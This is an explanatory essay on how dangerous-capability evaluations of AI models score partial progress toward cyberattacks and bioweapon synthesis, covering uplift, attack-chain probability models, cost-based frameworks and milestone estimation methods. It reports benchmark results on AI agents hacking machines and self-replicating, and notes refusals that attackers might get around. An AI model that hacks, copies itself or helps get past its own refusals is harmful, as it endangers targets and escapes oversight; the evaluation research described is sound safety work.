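# Partial progress toward a harmful outcome: when it signals real risk

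## Graded scores, pass-fail scores and the dispute over unfinished attacks

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would be dangerous if misused, such as breaking into a computer network or planning the production of a pathogen. AI developers evaluate their own models, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also run evaluations. One reason for testing, given in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), is that general-purpose models acquire abilities their developers did not foresee. A company could train a model with skills in deception, cyber offence or weapons design without intending to.

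Many of these tests end in partial success. For example, a model may find a real flaw in a program and write an attack that almost works, or draft a laboratory plan that lacks a step. Developers have to decide what to do with the model even though specialists disagree about how much danger such a result signals.

### Threat models and uplift

A score means little without a threat model, which is an account of who would cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. Carter Musheno explains the idea with a ladder and a gate in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is the expertise, money, equipment and access that actor can use to reach it. Few actors start from the ground, since a state laboratory or a criminal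 group already has much of its ladder, and an AI system adds some of the missing rungs. The same added rung may bring a trained specialist to the gate but leave a novice far below it.

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of success, or cuts their time or cost, compared with the tools they already have. A model that recites a protocol anyone could find with a search engine has shown knowledge but provided no uplift. The most direct way to measure uplift is a human uplift trial. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety work, describes this as a test of how far participants can carry out a difficult or dangerous task with an AI system's help. Many other capability evaluations record how far the model gets alone, so readers have to infer the uplift.

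Two cases show why that inference is hard. In software, an exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to do something the program's owner would forbid. People who find a flaw usually start with a proof of concept, an input that shows the flaw is real, for instance by causing a crash, but doesn't give control of the program. A working exploit reliably gives control. A near-working exploit gets past the crash but is stopped by a remaining defence, or works only once in several attempts. The counterpart in biology is a synthesis route with a step missing, a written plan for making a dangerous agent in which most steps are sound but one is absent or wrong. In both cases, the danger depends on who might finish the job (the finisher) and how much skill, time and money finishing it would still take (the remaining work).

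An evaluator with a copy of the target software can run an exploit and see what happens, but no responsible evaluator will make a biological agent to test a model's plan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts that ethics or cost may rule out testing a task from end to end. A biology result is therefore partial even when the model's plan is complete.

### Why evaluators began to give partial credit

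A pass-fail score, also called a binary score, counts only finished tasks. This works well for short tasks, where the share of correct answers separates strong models from weak ones. It works badly for an agent, a model that takes many actions on its own with software tools, when the task requires dozens of correct moves and most runs fail somewhere. Suppose one model gets stuck on the first move in all ten attempts, and another reaches the last move in all ten but gets it wrong. Both score zero out of ten. If a later model finishes three times in ten, the ability will seem to have appeared suddenly.

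A graded score (continuous or partial-credit, in some papers) gives credit for part of a task. Evaluators usually cut the task into milestones, which are checkable intermediate steps on the way to the finished task. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) describes a simple version, a benchmark called DeepRed that uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants break into machines that someone has made vulnerable on purpose. The designers took a public write-up of each solution, divided it into checkpoints such as recovering login credentials or gaining a first foothold, and marked each checkpoint as reached or not from the record of the agent's actions. The score is the sum

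c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where each c is 1 for a checkpoint reached and 0 otherwise.

DeepRed gives marks for observable results and none for using a particular tool. Each challenge has a single path to the solution, so the total mark also measures how far along that path the agent got. If a target has several ways in, a fixed list of checkpoints can miss progress along a route the list doesn't cover.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on a browser's code engine, awards sixteen separate marks, from reaching the flawed code up to full control. An agent keeps each mark it earns for the rest of the run, even if its later submissions fail to repeat that step, because exploit writers develop the pieces separately before joining them. This rule suits the purpose of finding where models stop, but it also lets an agent collect several marks without ever having one program that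 does all those things together, which is a reason for caution about a high graded total.

Each milestone is still scored pass-fail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats each stage of an attack as a Bernoulli variable, meaning it either succeeds or fails with some probability, and acknowledges that this leaves out detail. For example, an intruder might get in but leak identifying information, which would not stop the attack but would make hiding harder later. Early stages such as reconnaissance arguably cannot fail, and only the quality of the information gathered varies.

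A measure can also rise smoothly without giving partial credit on any single task. ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, published an example protocol that sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, from one to four minutes at level 0 up to 64 to 256 hours at level 6. Tasks at each level take about four times as long as those at the level below. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds the averages to get a number L, and converts it to a time horizon of H = 4ᴸ / 60 hours. A model that succeeds on every task at level 0, 94% at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3, 10% at level 4 and none at higher levels has an L of 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. The score reflects its success on shorter tasks even though it fails the longest ones.

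ARC Evals wanted a continuous, evenly spaced measure so that evaluators could forecast it, state a safety margin in its units and judge how close a developer was to needing new precautions. Google DeepMind's paper has a similar aim, since it defines a dangerous-capability evaluation as an assessment of whether a system is approaching a threshold or has passed one. Pass-fail scores are still used. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives both the average number of steps that models complete in a simulated attack on a company network and the number of attempts that reach the end.

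### The case that an unfinished attack is worthless

Evaluators learn more about a model from graded scores than from pass-fail scores, but they don't necessarily learn more about the danger it poses. One camp argues that an attack either works or doesn't, so a partial result gives an attacker nothing.

Exploit developers have a practical reason to think in pass-fail terms, because they can test whether an exploit works. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan describes having AI agents attack a small JavaScript interpreter. The test was simple. If you run the exploit and can then do the forbidden thing, "then you've won". Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher quoted in Willison (2026), calls exploit outcomes "straightforwardly testable success/failure trials". Both men argue that models will become good at this work because a program can check each attempt,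 but neither concludes that unfinished exploits are harmless.

In Isosceles' *An Introduction to Exploit Reliability*, the security researcher Ben Hawkes argues that poor reliability is a "deal breaker" for an attacker with one valuable target. Such an attacker may get only one or two clicks from the victim. If an exploit that mostly works fails at that moment, the victim may grow suspicious and call in technical experts, and the software's maker may find and fix the flaw the exploit depends on. Hawkes also describes turning a proof of concept into a saleable product as a different kind of work, which people do mostly in secret. Evidence from the exploit market partly supports him. Paganini (2018), in *Zerodium offers up to $500,000 for Linux Zero-Day exploits*, quotes the broker Zerodium as paying the highest rewards for "fully functional exploits" and contrasting itself with bounty programmes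 that accept proofs of concept for little money. Hawkes's argument applies less to an attacker who does not care which target falls, because, as he notes, that attacker can keep trying or move on to the next.

Scholars of weapons programmes make a stronger claim, that even a complete plan leaves most of the work undone. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley bases this claim on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully put into words. Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon, which a Russian institute designed. The institute sent extensive protocols and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the plant took five years to achieve production. The plant's staff overcame the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the protocol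 to the site took three additional years of experiment. On this account, text often cannot supply the missing part of a synthesis route. A novice would also struggle to spot the wrong step in an AI-written protocol, and an agent in a flask still has to go through production, scale-up and dissemination before it is a weapon.

On the podcast Hear This Idea, she adds that leading smallpox specialists at a new Soviet facility spent about five years learning weapons work, with experienced weapons scientists training them. Filippa Lentzos and three co-authors similarly judged in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2024 that the leap from scientific theory to bioweapons reality "has rarely occurred". These histories are good evidence of how much work remains, but weaker evidence that no one can finish it, since Stepnogorsk did eventually produce the weapon.

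### The case that people finish the job

The opposing camp focuses on the person who would finish the attack. It argues that few attackers begin with nothing, and that a partial result helps a capable person if it saves them weeks of effort or the need to hire someone with a skill they lack, even if the model doesn't complete the attack.

For exploits, the best support comes, surprisingly, from Hawkes again. In Isosceles' *Exploit Equivalence Classes*, he separates a bug from a primitive, a generic ability that the bug gives, such as writing to any address in memory. Once somebody has turned a primitive into a full exploit, any new bug that yields the same primitive on the same platform, under the same defences, counts as exploitable without anyone writing a new exploit. He proposed this to help defenders sort bug reports, but it also applies to attackers, since a model that stops at such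 a primitive has left only work that others have already shown how to do. He adds that one person's failure to exploit a bug proves little, because someone else may succeed. The reasoning holds only while the platform and defences stay the same. In his example, a pair of primitives that used to prove a bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine fully exploitable no longer does so now that the engine has a new sandbox around it.

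Lee and Brumley describe exploitation as a ladder that attackers climb by acquiring one ability after another, each calling for different skills. Some buyers will pay for partial progress. SC Magazine quotes the broker Crowdfense as offering to evaluate partial chains (sets of linked exploits that do not yet reach full control) "on a case-by-case basis". This suggests that an unfinished chain can be worth something, though it does not establish how much.

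In biology the leading advocates are Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*. They reject the premise that weapons development requires tacit knowledge and argue that assessments based on it underestimate the risk. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive. They use this case and past efforts to document laboratory work with viruses to derive elements of success that a language model can put into words. They also report dialogues in which three models from 2024 gave guidance they judge accurate for recovering a live virus. In the edition that RAND published in December 2025, they warn of a "false sense of security".

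Their evidence does not address Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that living organisms respond to humidity, water and handling in ways that make expertise with one agent a poor guide to another. The dialogues test instructions, and the man in the case study worked with chemicals. Still, she grants that AI tools may help experts diagnose problems in their experiments, as long as the experts check the answers in the laboratory. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether AI could help a trained person complete an attack than about whether it could help a novice do so.

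How much partial progress matters depends on which part of the task is hard. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* frames this as a question of whether the difficulty is in finding information, in which case AI makes a large difference, or in carrying out physical procedures that depend on feel and years of practice. A partial result matters most when the model has done the hard part and only the easy part remains, and a count of milestones alone does not show which part is hard.

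### Help today, forecasts and hidden ability

People on both sides often confuse three questions about a partial result: whether it helps an attacker today, whether it predicts what the next model will do, and whether it shows ability that weak elicitation has hidden. Elicitation is the effort, in prompts, tools and computing budget, that evaluators put into drawing out what a model can do. A synthesis route with a missing step may be useless to novices this year and still be a fair sign that next year's model will supply the step.

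How much a model helps attackers today depends on the people using it, so the evidence has to come from trials with people or records of real attacks. A model's score alone cannot settle the question. ARC Evals says its protocol covers only systems able to do harm end to end without humans as the bottleneck, and would miss a model that enabled many more people to create a pandemic by advising them. A low score on that protocol therefore doesn't answer Brent and McKelvey's argument.

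Prediction requires a measure that changes regularly as models improve. ARC Evals acknowledged that it had not verified this for its own metric, and that the hours a task takes a human are a poor guide to its difficulty for a model. Milestone scores have the same weakness because one step may be far harder than the rest. Scores can then climb steadily up to that step and stall for several generations of models, and a forecast based on the early climb will be too high.

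A near miss may understate a model's ability because of a clumsy prompt, a small budget or a bug in the task, so ARC Evals tells evaluators to read the record of every run that fell short to find out why. It also suggests asking whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the score. Lee and Brumley ran models without help, with coaching during the run, and with the vendor's own command-line tool. On one bug, the vendor's tool was enough to take a model from partial to full control. Heelan would like AI companies to publish how much computing they used to attack hard, real targets even when they produced no working exploits. A failed search puts some bound on what the model can do if it used billions of tokens, but almost no bound if it consisted of a few short runs.

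## What an unfinished result is worth to an attacker

Most attacks need several things to go right in order, such as getting into a network, gaining control of an important machine and taking data without setting off an alarm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treat such an attack as a chain of stages and write its chance of success as a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

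Here p₁ is the chance of passing the first stage, and each later p is the chance of passing that stage given success in all the earlier ones. They call this an AND gate because the attack fails if any stage fails. To estimate harm, they multiply P by the number of attempts in a year and the average harm of a successful attack. A partial result can therefore raise expected harm by improving the odds of each attempt, or by making attempts cheap enough that more people try.

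### Worth as a chance and as a cost

The worth of a partial result to a given person is the chance that this person succeeds with it minus the chance without it:

W = P(with the result) − P(without it)

The value of an unfinished result to an attacker is the uplift it gives them. That uplift depends on the attacker as much as on the result, because the chance of completing each remaining stage depends on who attempts it.

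Remaining work gives a parallel definition. If C is the cost of the work a person still has to do, the saving is

V = C(without the result) − C(with it)

The chances of completing each stage of an attack multiply, but the time each stage takes adds up. A model that completes a stage which would have taken an attacker three weeks therefore saves three weeks, however hard the other stages are. Whether the saving matters depends on how long the attacker is willing to spend. A gang that abandons any job longer than two months still won't carry out an attack cut from a year to nine months, but it could carry out one cut from ten weeks to seven. Measuring the change in the chance of success suits attackers who may never complete a stage alone, such as novices in a laboratory, while measuring the time saved suits skilled attackers who would eventually succeed anyway.

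### A novice and an expert

Suppose an attack has five stages, and a novice has a 0.5 chance of completing each of the first four and a 0.001 chance of completing the fifth. Unaided, the novice succeeds with probability 0.5⁴ × 0.001, or about 0.00006 (one attempt in 16,000). An AI model that completes only the four easy stages raises that chance to 0.001, and a model that completes only the hard stage raises it to 0.0625. If evaluators gave equal marks for each stage, the first model would score 80% and the second 20%. The table adds an expert who has a 0.8 chance at every stage.

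| Finisher | Unaided | With the first four stages complete (score 80%) | With only the fifth stage complete (score 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.00006 | 0.001 | 0.0625 |
| Expert | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.41 |

The 20% result is worth about 67 times as much as the 80% result to the novice. The expert finds every stage equally hard, so only the number of remaining stages matters, and the 80% result is worth more (0.47 versus 0.08).

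The numbers are invented, but they show how reports of uplift can mislead. Four finished stages multiply the novice's chance of success by sixteen and the expert's by only 2.4, yet they add about 500 times as much to the expert's chance as to the novice's. A headline about a sixteenfold gain for novices could be accurate even if the gain were roughly one extra success in a thousand attempts. The number of attackers also matters, since about 500 novices trying once each would add as many successes as one expert. That might be a real worry for cheap online crime, but it is less of one for an attack that needs a laboratory, which far fewer people can attempt.

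### The same arithmetic in economics

Economists use the same multiplication to describe work in which one mistake can ruin the whole product. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his formula, a firm's expected output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, where each q is the average share of the product's value that remains after one worker does one task. Within a chain of tasks, quantity does not make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one.

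In Kremer's model, raising the quality of one task adds output in proportion to the product of the qualities at all the other tasks. Firms whose other workers are already good therefore bid the most for another good worker, and skilled workers end up together. Attackers don't have to bid for AI help, since anyone with access to a model can ask it for the same stage, but a given finished stage still adds most to the chances of someone who is already good at the rest. Small differences in skill also compound, so a person with a 0.9 chance at each of ten stages finishes 35% of the time, while someone with a 0.8 chance finishes 11% of the time.

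Kremer's q can describe partial losses as well as outright failures. A worker with a q of 0.95 might ruin 5% of items or lose 5% of the value of every item, and a factory that makes thousands of items loses about the same amount either way. The difference matters to an attacker who has one chance at one target. Stolen data with a few files missing may be all the attacker needs, but an exploit that fails outright may alert the victim.

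Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, makes the degree of substitution adjustable. He combines inputs with a power mean, which for n separate stages is

M = ((z₁^η + z₂^η + … + zₙ^η) / n)^(1/η)

where z is the quality of each stage and η (eta) sets how far a good stage can make up for a bad one. At η = 1, M is the ordinary average. At η = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product and so ranks results just as the product formula does. As η falls towards minus infinity, M approaches the value of the worst stage, the weakest link.

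This formula can express the dispute over scoring. Each stage counts as 1 if the model finishes it and 0 if it doesn't. A graded score is the average, so success at one stage fully makes up for failure at another. A pass-fail score is the minimum, so a single failure makes it 0. A human finisher's position lies between the two, because the finisher replaces the 0 with their own chance of completing that stage. For the novice in the example, the three measures are as follows.

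| Novice's position | Average | Geometric mean | Worst stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| First four stages complete | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Only the fifth stage complete | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.5 |

The average alone favours the model that did the easy work.

Jones points out that a manual on making socks is of little use to a firm that can't import knitting machines, buy thread or rely on the electricity supply. CSIS similarly argues that AI may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges. But Jones also argues that firms in rich countries have enough substitutes that such problems seldom stop production. A state laboratory is in a similar position because it can turn to other suppliers and specialists. Once he allowed for substitution, Jones found that complementarity often had smaller effects than one might expect, so a missing step won't necessarily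 stop an attacker.

### Errors and handovers

The worked example assumes that the AI model's partial result is correct. Real partial results contain mistakes, and how much those mistakes hinder whoever finishes the work depends on whether that person can spot them.

Kremer considers work done in stages, where people can detect a mistake and stop before putting more work into a defective item. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas and another would paint most of a figure, and if the result was acceptable, Rembrandt would add the face and hands. In this kind of work, the most skilled workers take the last stages, because a mistake there destroys more of other people's work. An attacker who receives a partial result can likewise finish it or reject it, provided he can judge the earlier work.

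Suppose an AI model gets each of the first four stages right 60% of the time. An expert who cannot see the errors and builds on the model's output succeeds with probability 0.6⁴ × 0.8, or about 0.10. That is less than a third of the expert's unaided chance, so the partial result leaves the expert worse off. An expert who spots every error and redoes the faulty stage, with the usual 0.8 chance of success, gets through each of the four stages 92% of the time and finishes with probability 0.57. Unchecked help improves the odds only where the model is more reliable than the person it replaces. It helps the novice slightly, since the model's 0.6 is higher than the novice's 0.5, but the fifth stage still limits the novice's overall chance to about 0.00013.

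This calculation may overestimate the expert, because the stages that defeat a model may also be harder than usual for people. It also differs between the two main domains, because exploit developers can test their code immediately, while an error in a laboratory protocol may appear only after weeks of experiments. How long people take to find and repair such faults has to be measured.

A correct result also has to reach the finisher in a usable form. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study firms that divide a sequence of steps between AI and people. Every step must succeed, a person has to check AI output before relying on it, and passing unfinished work between workers adds to the firm's costs. When the AI does several neighbouring steps, the person checks only the last one, so in their model the checking cost stays fixed as the run of steps grows.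 A firm may therefore give the AI a step that a person would do better in isolation, if the AI already does the neighbouring steps.

By this reasoning, it matters which stages are finished as well as how many. A model that completes stages two, three and four of a five-stage attack would score 60%, the same as one that completes stages one, three and five. But the first leaves two handovers, one from the person to the model and one back, while the second leaves four. Similarly, if a model earned ExploitBench marks for pieces of an exploit in separate attempts, somebody still has to join them.

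Demirer and colleagues found the expected pattern in ordinary business. AI did runs of consecutive steps far more often than chance would produce, and firms gave AI a smaller share of the steps suited to it when those steps were scattered through a workflow. Some of the evidence relies on task sequences that a language model put in order, although the researchers checked these against sequences from other sources. None of the evidence concerns attackers, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect would be in an attack.

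Their theory implies that better AI may change little for a while, because no new division of labour improves on the current one, and then make a much longer run of AI steps worthwhile all at once. A graded score could therefore rise smoothly while attackers' behaviour barely changes at first and then changes suddenly.

### Stages that affect one another

The product formula is exact if each p is the chance of success given success at all earlier stages. Anterola and colleagues point out that it then follows from the chain rule of probability. In practice, evaluators and forecasters often estimate each stage separately for a mixed group of attackers and multiply the averages.

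Multiplying the average success rates of each stage can understate the danger. If half of all attackers are strong and pass each stage 90% of the time, while the other half are weak and pass each stage 10% of the time, the average at every stage is 50%. Multiplying the averages over four stages gives a success rate of 6%. The true rate is 33%, about five times higher, because nine in ten of the attackers who pass the first stage are strong, and they tend to pass the later stages too.

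Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they neglect correlation between stages, and a comparison in their appendix suggests how far off such an estimate can be. They compare the product of their stage chances, 0.084, with the 0.60 success rate of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 that completed six of ten runs of AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Ten runs is a small sample, but the lower end of a 95% interval is still about 0.26, three times the product. Correlation may not explain the whole gap, because the two figures describe different attacks. The stage chances come from a ransomware profile in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, whereas the simulation ends in the takeover of a network and starts every agent from the same point of entry.

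Better early work can also make later stages of an attack more likely to succeed. If a modeller sets the chance of success at reconnaissance, the study of the target, to 100%, better reconnaissance from an AI can't raise the modelled chance that the whole attack succeeds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* recommends counting the gain in a later stage instead, for example as a better chance of getting past antivirus software. A milestone list that gives one mark for reconnaissance, whatever its quality, also misses this gain.

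A partial result may also change how well people do the remaining stages. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) starts from Kremer's product and gives the worker a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker spends the freed time on the rest and does them better. In the example, a novice with four stages complete could spend five times as long on the fifth. If the chance of success grew in proportion to the time, it would rise from 0.001 to 0.005, which is still tiny. An expert short of time could gain far more, because busy teams have to skimp on careful work. The effect is small when people lack the necessary knowledge and larger when they only lack time.

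### Other routes to the same end

So far the attack has had a single path. Where an attacker can get past a stage in either of two ways, Anterola and colleagues use an OR gate, and their example is getting into a network by deceiving an employee or by using a software flaw:

p = 1 − (1 − p_phish)(1 − p_vuln)

An alternative route past the hardest stage can change which partial result is worth more to an attacker. Suppose the novice has a second way past the fifth stage, perhaps buying the missing piece, which works one time in ten. The chance of passing that stage rises from 0.001 to about 0.10, and the novice's unaided chance of finishing the attack rises from 0.00006 to about 0.006. Completing the four easy stages now raises the chance of finishing to 0.10, while completing only the hard stage raises it to 0.0625, so the 80% result is now more valuable. An evaluator who calls a stage the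 bottleneck is therefore assuming that the attacker has no easier way past it, which can be false when stolen passwords or ready-made tools are for sale.

Some attackers can also choose among targets. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links slow the economic benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damaging one link in a chain that people depend on can do great harm. An attacker needs only one complete attack to succeed, so the defender has to protect every link. An agent that fails against a well-kept server may succeed, with the same skills, against a neglected one that the same business relies on. This leaves defenders more exposed, but it does not add value to a plan that would fail against every target.

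### Where an attack costs most

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) base the evaluation in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* on what attacks cost. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is "cost collapse", in which AI sharply reduces the time, money or skill needed for stages that used to demand a lot of it. Those stages have kept complex attacks in the hands of well-funded groups. They compare their method to measuring inflation, with a basket of typical attacks in place of a basket of groceries.

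The researchers first chose seven types of attack, drawing on reports of past breaches and more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in attacks. The types include phishing, ransomware and other malware, and attacks that use previously unknown flaws. The researchers then identified the bottlenecks in each type, chose tests of whether a model could reduce the cost of those stages, and proposed combining the results into a "cost differential score". They suggest measuring the time saved compared with a person working without AI, the success rate, the skill still required, and how easily the model could repeat the task on many targets.

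To find the bottlenecks, the researchers asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate the cost of thirteen damaging attacks carried out since 2010, such as WannaCry, SolarWinds and the Equifax breach. Each expert estimated the working days and direct expenses that a Google security expert of medium skill would need to repeat each phase of an attack without AI. The researchers priced a year of that expert's time at $500,000 and counted any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost as a bottleneck.

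| Phase of the attack | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 19.2% | 7 |
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious tool) | 35.9% | 9 |
| Delivery (getting it to the target) | 8.3% | 4 |
| Exploitation (using a flaw to get in) | 9.8% | 4 |
| Installation (keeping a foothold) | 3.2% | 2 |
| Command and control (directing the intrusion remotely) | 6.4% | 3 |
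| Actions on objectives (theft or damage) | 17.6% | 5 |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they probably average over all thirteen attacks, including those in which the phase was cheap. By these figures, a model that did all the weaponization for free would cut the cost of a typical attack by about a third, and one that did only the installation would cut it by 3%. Automating any single phase would not make the whole attack cheap for a competent professional. For large data breaches, the experts spread the costs more evenly across phases, so the most that automating one phase could save would be even smaller.

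The estimates cover only thirteen attacks and come from ten experts at one company. Removing SolarWinds alone lowers the average cost of the final phase from $525,000 to $16,500. The experts also worked from a detailed description of what the attackers had done, so the estimates probably leave out part of the cost of devising the attack. A beginner may never get through a phase that takes an expert two days, and the breakdown of expert costs wouldn't show this.

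Rodriguez and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model now well behind newer systems, 50 private hacking challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. It solved 11, with success rates of 40% on avoiding detection and blame, 30% on writing malware, 11% on gathering information and about 6% on exploiting flaws. They concluded that models of that time mainly added speed and scale to what attackers could already do. In the harm formula, that means more attempts but little change in the chance of doing something new.

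The paper reports its results as solve rates and as a heatmap of possible cost reductions, and estimating the reductions from the solve rates still takes judgement. The model often gave a command with the wrong option or an invented setting, and in a long task one such slip could spoil the run. The scoring counted only recovery of the hidden flag, so we can't tell from the solve rates how many failed runs a practised attacker could have fixed in a minute.

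## Estimating the chance of completion from partial progress

A model that fails every run of a task has a solve rate of zero, but its real chance of success may be as high as a few per cent. After 100 failures in a row, an evaluator can rule out only a chance above about 3%, with 95% confidence. If each run succeeds with probability P, the first success takes 1/P runs on average, so a model with a one-in-10,000 chance would need about 10,000 runs, each of which can last hours. An evaluator who knows how often the model gets through each part of the task can instead try to calculate P without seeing the model finish. This estimate applies to the model working alone, without a human to finish the task.

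### Multiplying milestone pass rates

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) proposed two ways to estimate an AI agent's chance of completing a dangerous-capability test from its partial progress. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024, *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*) analyzed the statistics of both methods and checked the estimates against solve rates they measured directly.

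The milestone method starts from a list of milestones that the agent has to pass in a fixed order. For each milestone, the evaluator prepares a state in which all the earlier steps are complete, starts the agent there several times and records how often it passes. The estimate is the product of the pass rates:

P = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance that an agent that has passed the first milestone also passes the second. The estimate multiplies the probabilities of the stages, as modellers do for whole attacks, but it uses one model's measured pass rates instead of forecasts about attackers.

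Phuong and colleagues prepared the starting states from a human-written solution. They also adjusted the raw pass rates, since a single milestone with no passes would otherwise make the product of the rates zero. They assumed that, before the test, every pass rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely. Under this assumption, ten failures in ten runs give an average pass rate of one in twelve. They also reported an upper limit that the true chance had a 97.5% probability of being below.

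Testing each milestone separately makes better use of each run. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each one time in twenty, so it completes one run in 400 (0.0025). In 100 full runs, about 95 would fail at the first milestone and provide no data on the second, and the evaluator would have a 78% chance of seeing no completions. Testing each milestone 100 times takes at most about twice as much work and cuts the standard error of the estimated completion rate from 0.005 to 0.0016. Højmark and colleagues argue that splitting a task this way almost always gives a steadier estimate, provided the agent must pass every milestone to complete the task.

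### Converting human help into bits

Some models cannot pass a milestone even from a prepared state. For those cases Phuong and colleagues brought in a human expert, in a method called expert best-of-N. Each time the agent is about to act, the evaluator samples N possible next steps from the model and ranks them from most to least probable. The expert goes down the ranking and picks the first step that seems to make progress. If that step is number i in the ranking, the expert's help counts as

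log₂(i(i + 1)) bits,

where one bit is the information that settles an even choice between two options. To turn help into a chance of success for the unaided model, the evaluator halves the chance once for every bit, which over k steps comes to

P ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × … × 1/(iₖ(iₖ + 1))

If the expert picks the top candidate, then the third, then the top one again, the help adds up to about 5.6 bits and the estimated chance of completion is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or about 2%. The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1 over an infinite list. They are a prior, an assumption fixed in advance about how likely each rank is to hold the useful step, and were not measured on the model under test.

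### A test on ten tasks

To check the two methods, Højmark and colleagues assembled ten tasks that models solve often enough to give a measurable rate, some adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The tasks involved a command line, Python programs, logic and arithmetic, and each had two to eight milestones. They chose tasks in which every step depends on the result of the one before, which suits the milestone method. They gave six tasks to GPT-4o and four to the weaker GPT-3.5, with 100 full runs per task and 100 samples per milestone. For every milestone after the first, each sample started from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone.

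They graded the full runs in two ways. Strict grading counted a run as a success only if the agent submitted the correct value for every milestone, in order, and the correct final answer. Outcome grading checked only the final answer. Results from five of the ten tasks show the range.

| Task | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Full runs, strict grading | Full runs, final answer only | Expert best-of-N estimate |
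|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 95% (97%) | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |
| Analysing a file of food sales | 77% (84%) | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Calculating quantities of freon | 56% (65%) | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Following clues through folders | 39% (48%) | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Changing a program, running it and changing it again | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |

Under strict grading, the milestone method did well, and only the program-changing task had a measured rate outside the estimate's 97.5% interval. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten tasks had measured rates outside their intervals, all of them above the estimate.

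Multiplying the milestone probabilities can underestimate an agent's chance of success, because the agent can reach the right answer without passing the milestones in order. The product covers only the planned route and leaves out the chance of succeeding by any other. In the folder task, 79 of 100 runs ended with the right answer, but only 46 had submitted every intermediate result correctly and in sequence. The other 33 skipped a step, took the steps out of order or never submitted one of the intermediate results. Højmark and colleagues expect the gap to grow as tasks become more complex. Someone debugging a large program, for example, can fix the faults in many orders, and a list that prescribes one order leaves out the others. Most attacks can also succeed by more than one route, so a low milestone estimate for an attack is weak evidence that it will fail.

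The size of the error is less certain when success is rare. Evaluators use the milestone method when the success rate is too low to measure, but nine of the ten tasks had final-answer rates of 25% or more. On the one task where success was rare, the estimate was about thirty times too low. But the measured rate came from three successes in 100 runs, which are compatible with a true rate from 0.6% to 8.5%. The method could also overestimate the rate, because a person may prepare a cleaner starting state than an agent would leave, making the next step easier.

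Evaluators can measure the pass rate at each step without prepared states by letting full runs continue and counting how many pass each step. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports such counts for newer models on a test in which an agent has to break into a machine and set up a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, completed 6 of 43 attempts (14%). Of the attempts that reached each step, at least 81% passed it, except at the last step, where 23% did. Multiplying these pass rates gives the ordinary solve rate, so it adds no precision, but the individual rates show which step is the main obstacle.

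The same tables show two ways in which milestone counts mislead. For GPT-5.1, 78 runs passed a step that only 77 were recorded as reaching, so either a run got there without registering the previous step or someone miscounted. The counts also make refusals look like inability. Only 41% of GPT-5.4's attempts found the model's files, but 94% did among attempts in which GPT-5.4 did not refuse. The higher figure applies to an attacker who can get around the refusals.

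### Why counting bits goes wrong

Expert best-of-N did much worse than the milestone method. Its estimates were too low on all ten tasks and had little relation to the true rates, even though Højmark and colleagues left out the guided runs that failed, which should have pushed the estimates up. The clearest example is the task of doubling a number, which has eight trivial steps and which the model completed 96% of the time. If the expert accepts the top candidate at all eight steps, the estimate is (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%, which is what the method returned.

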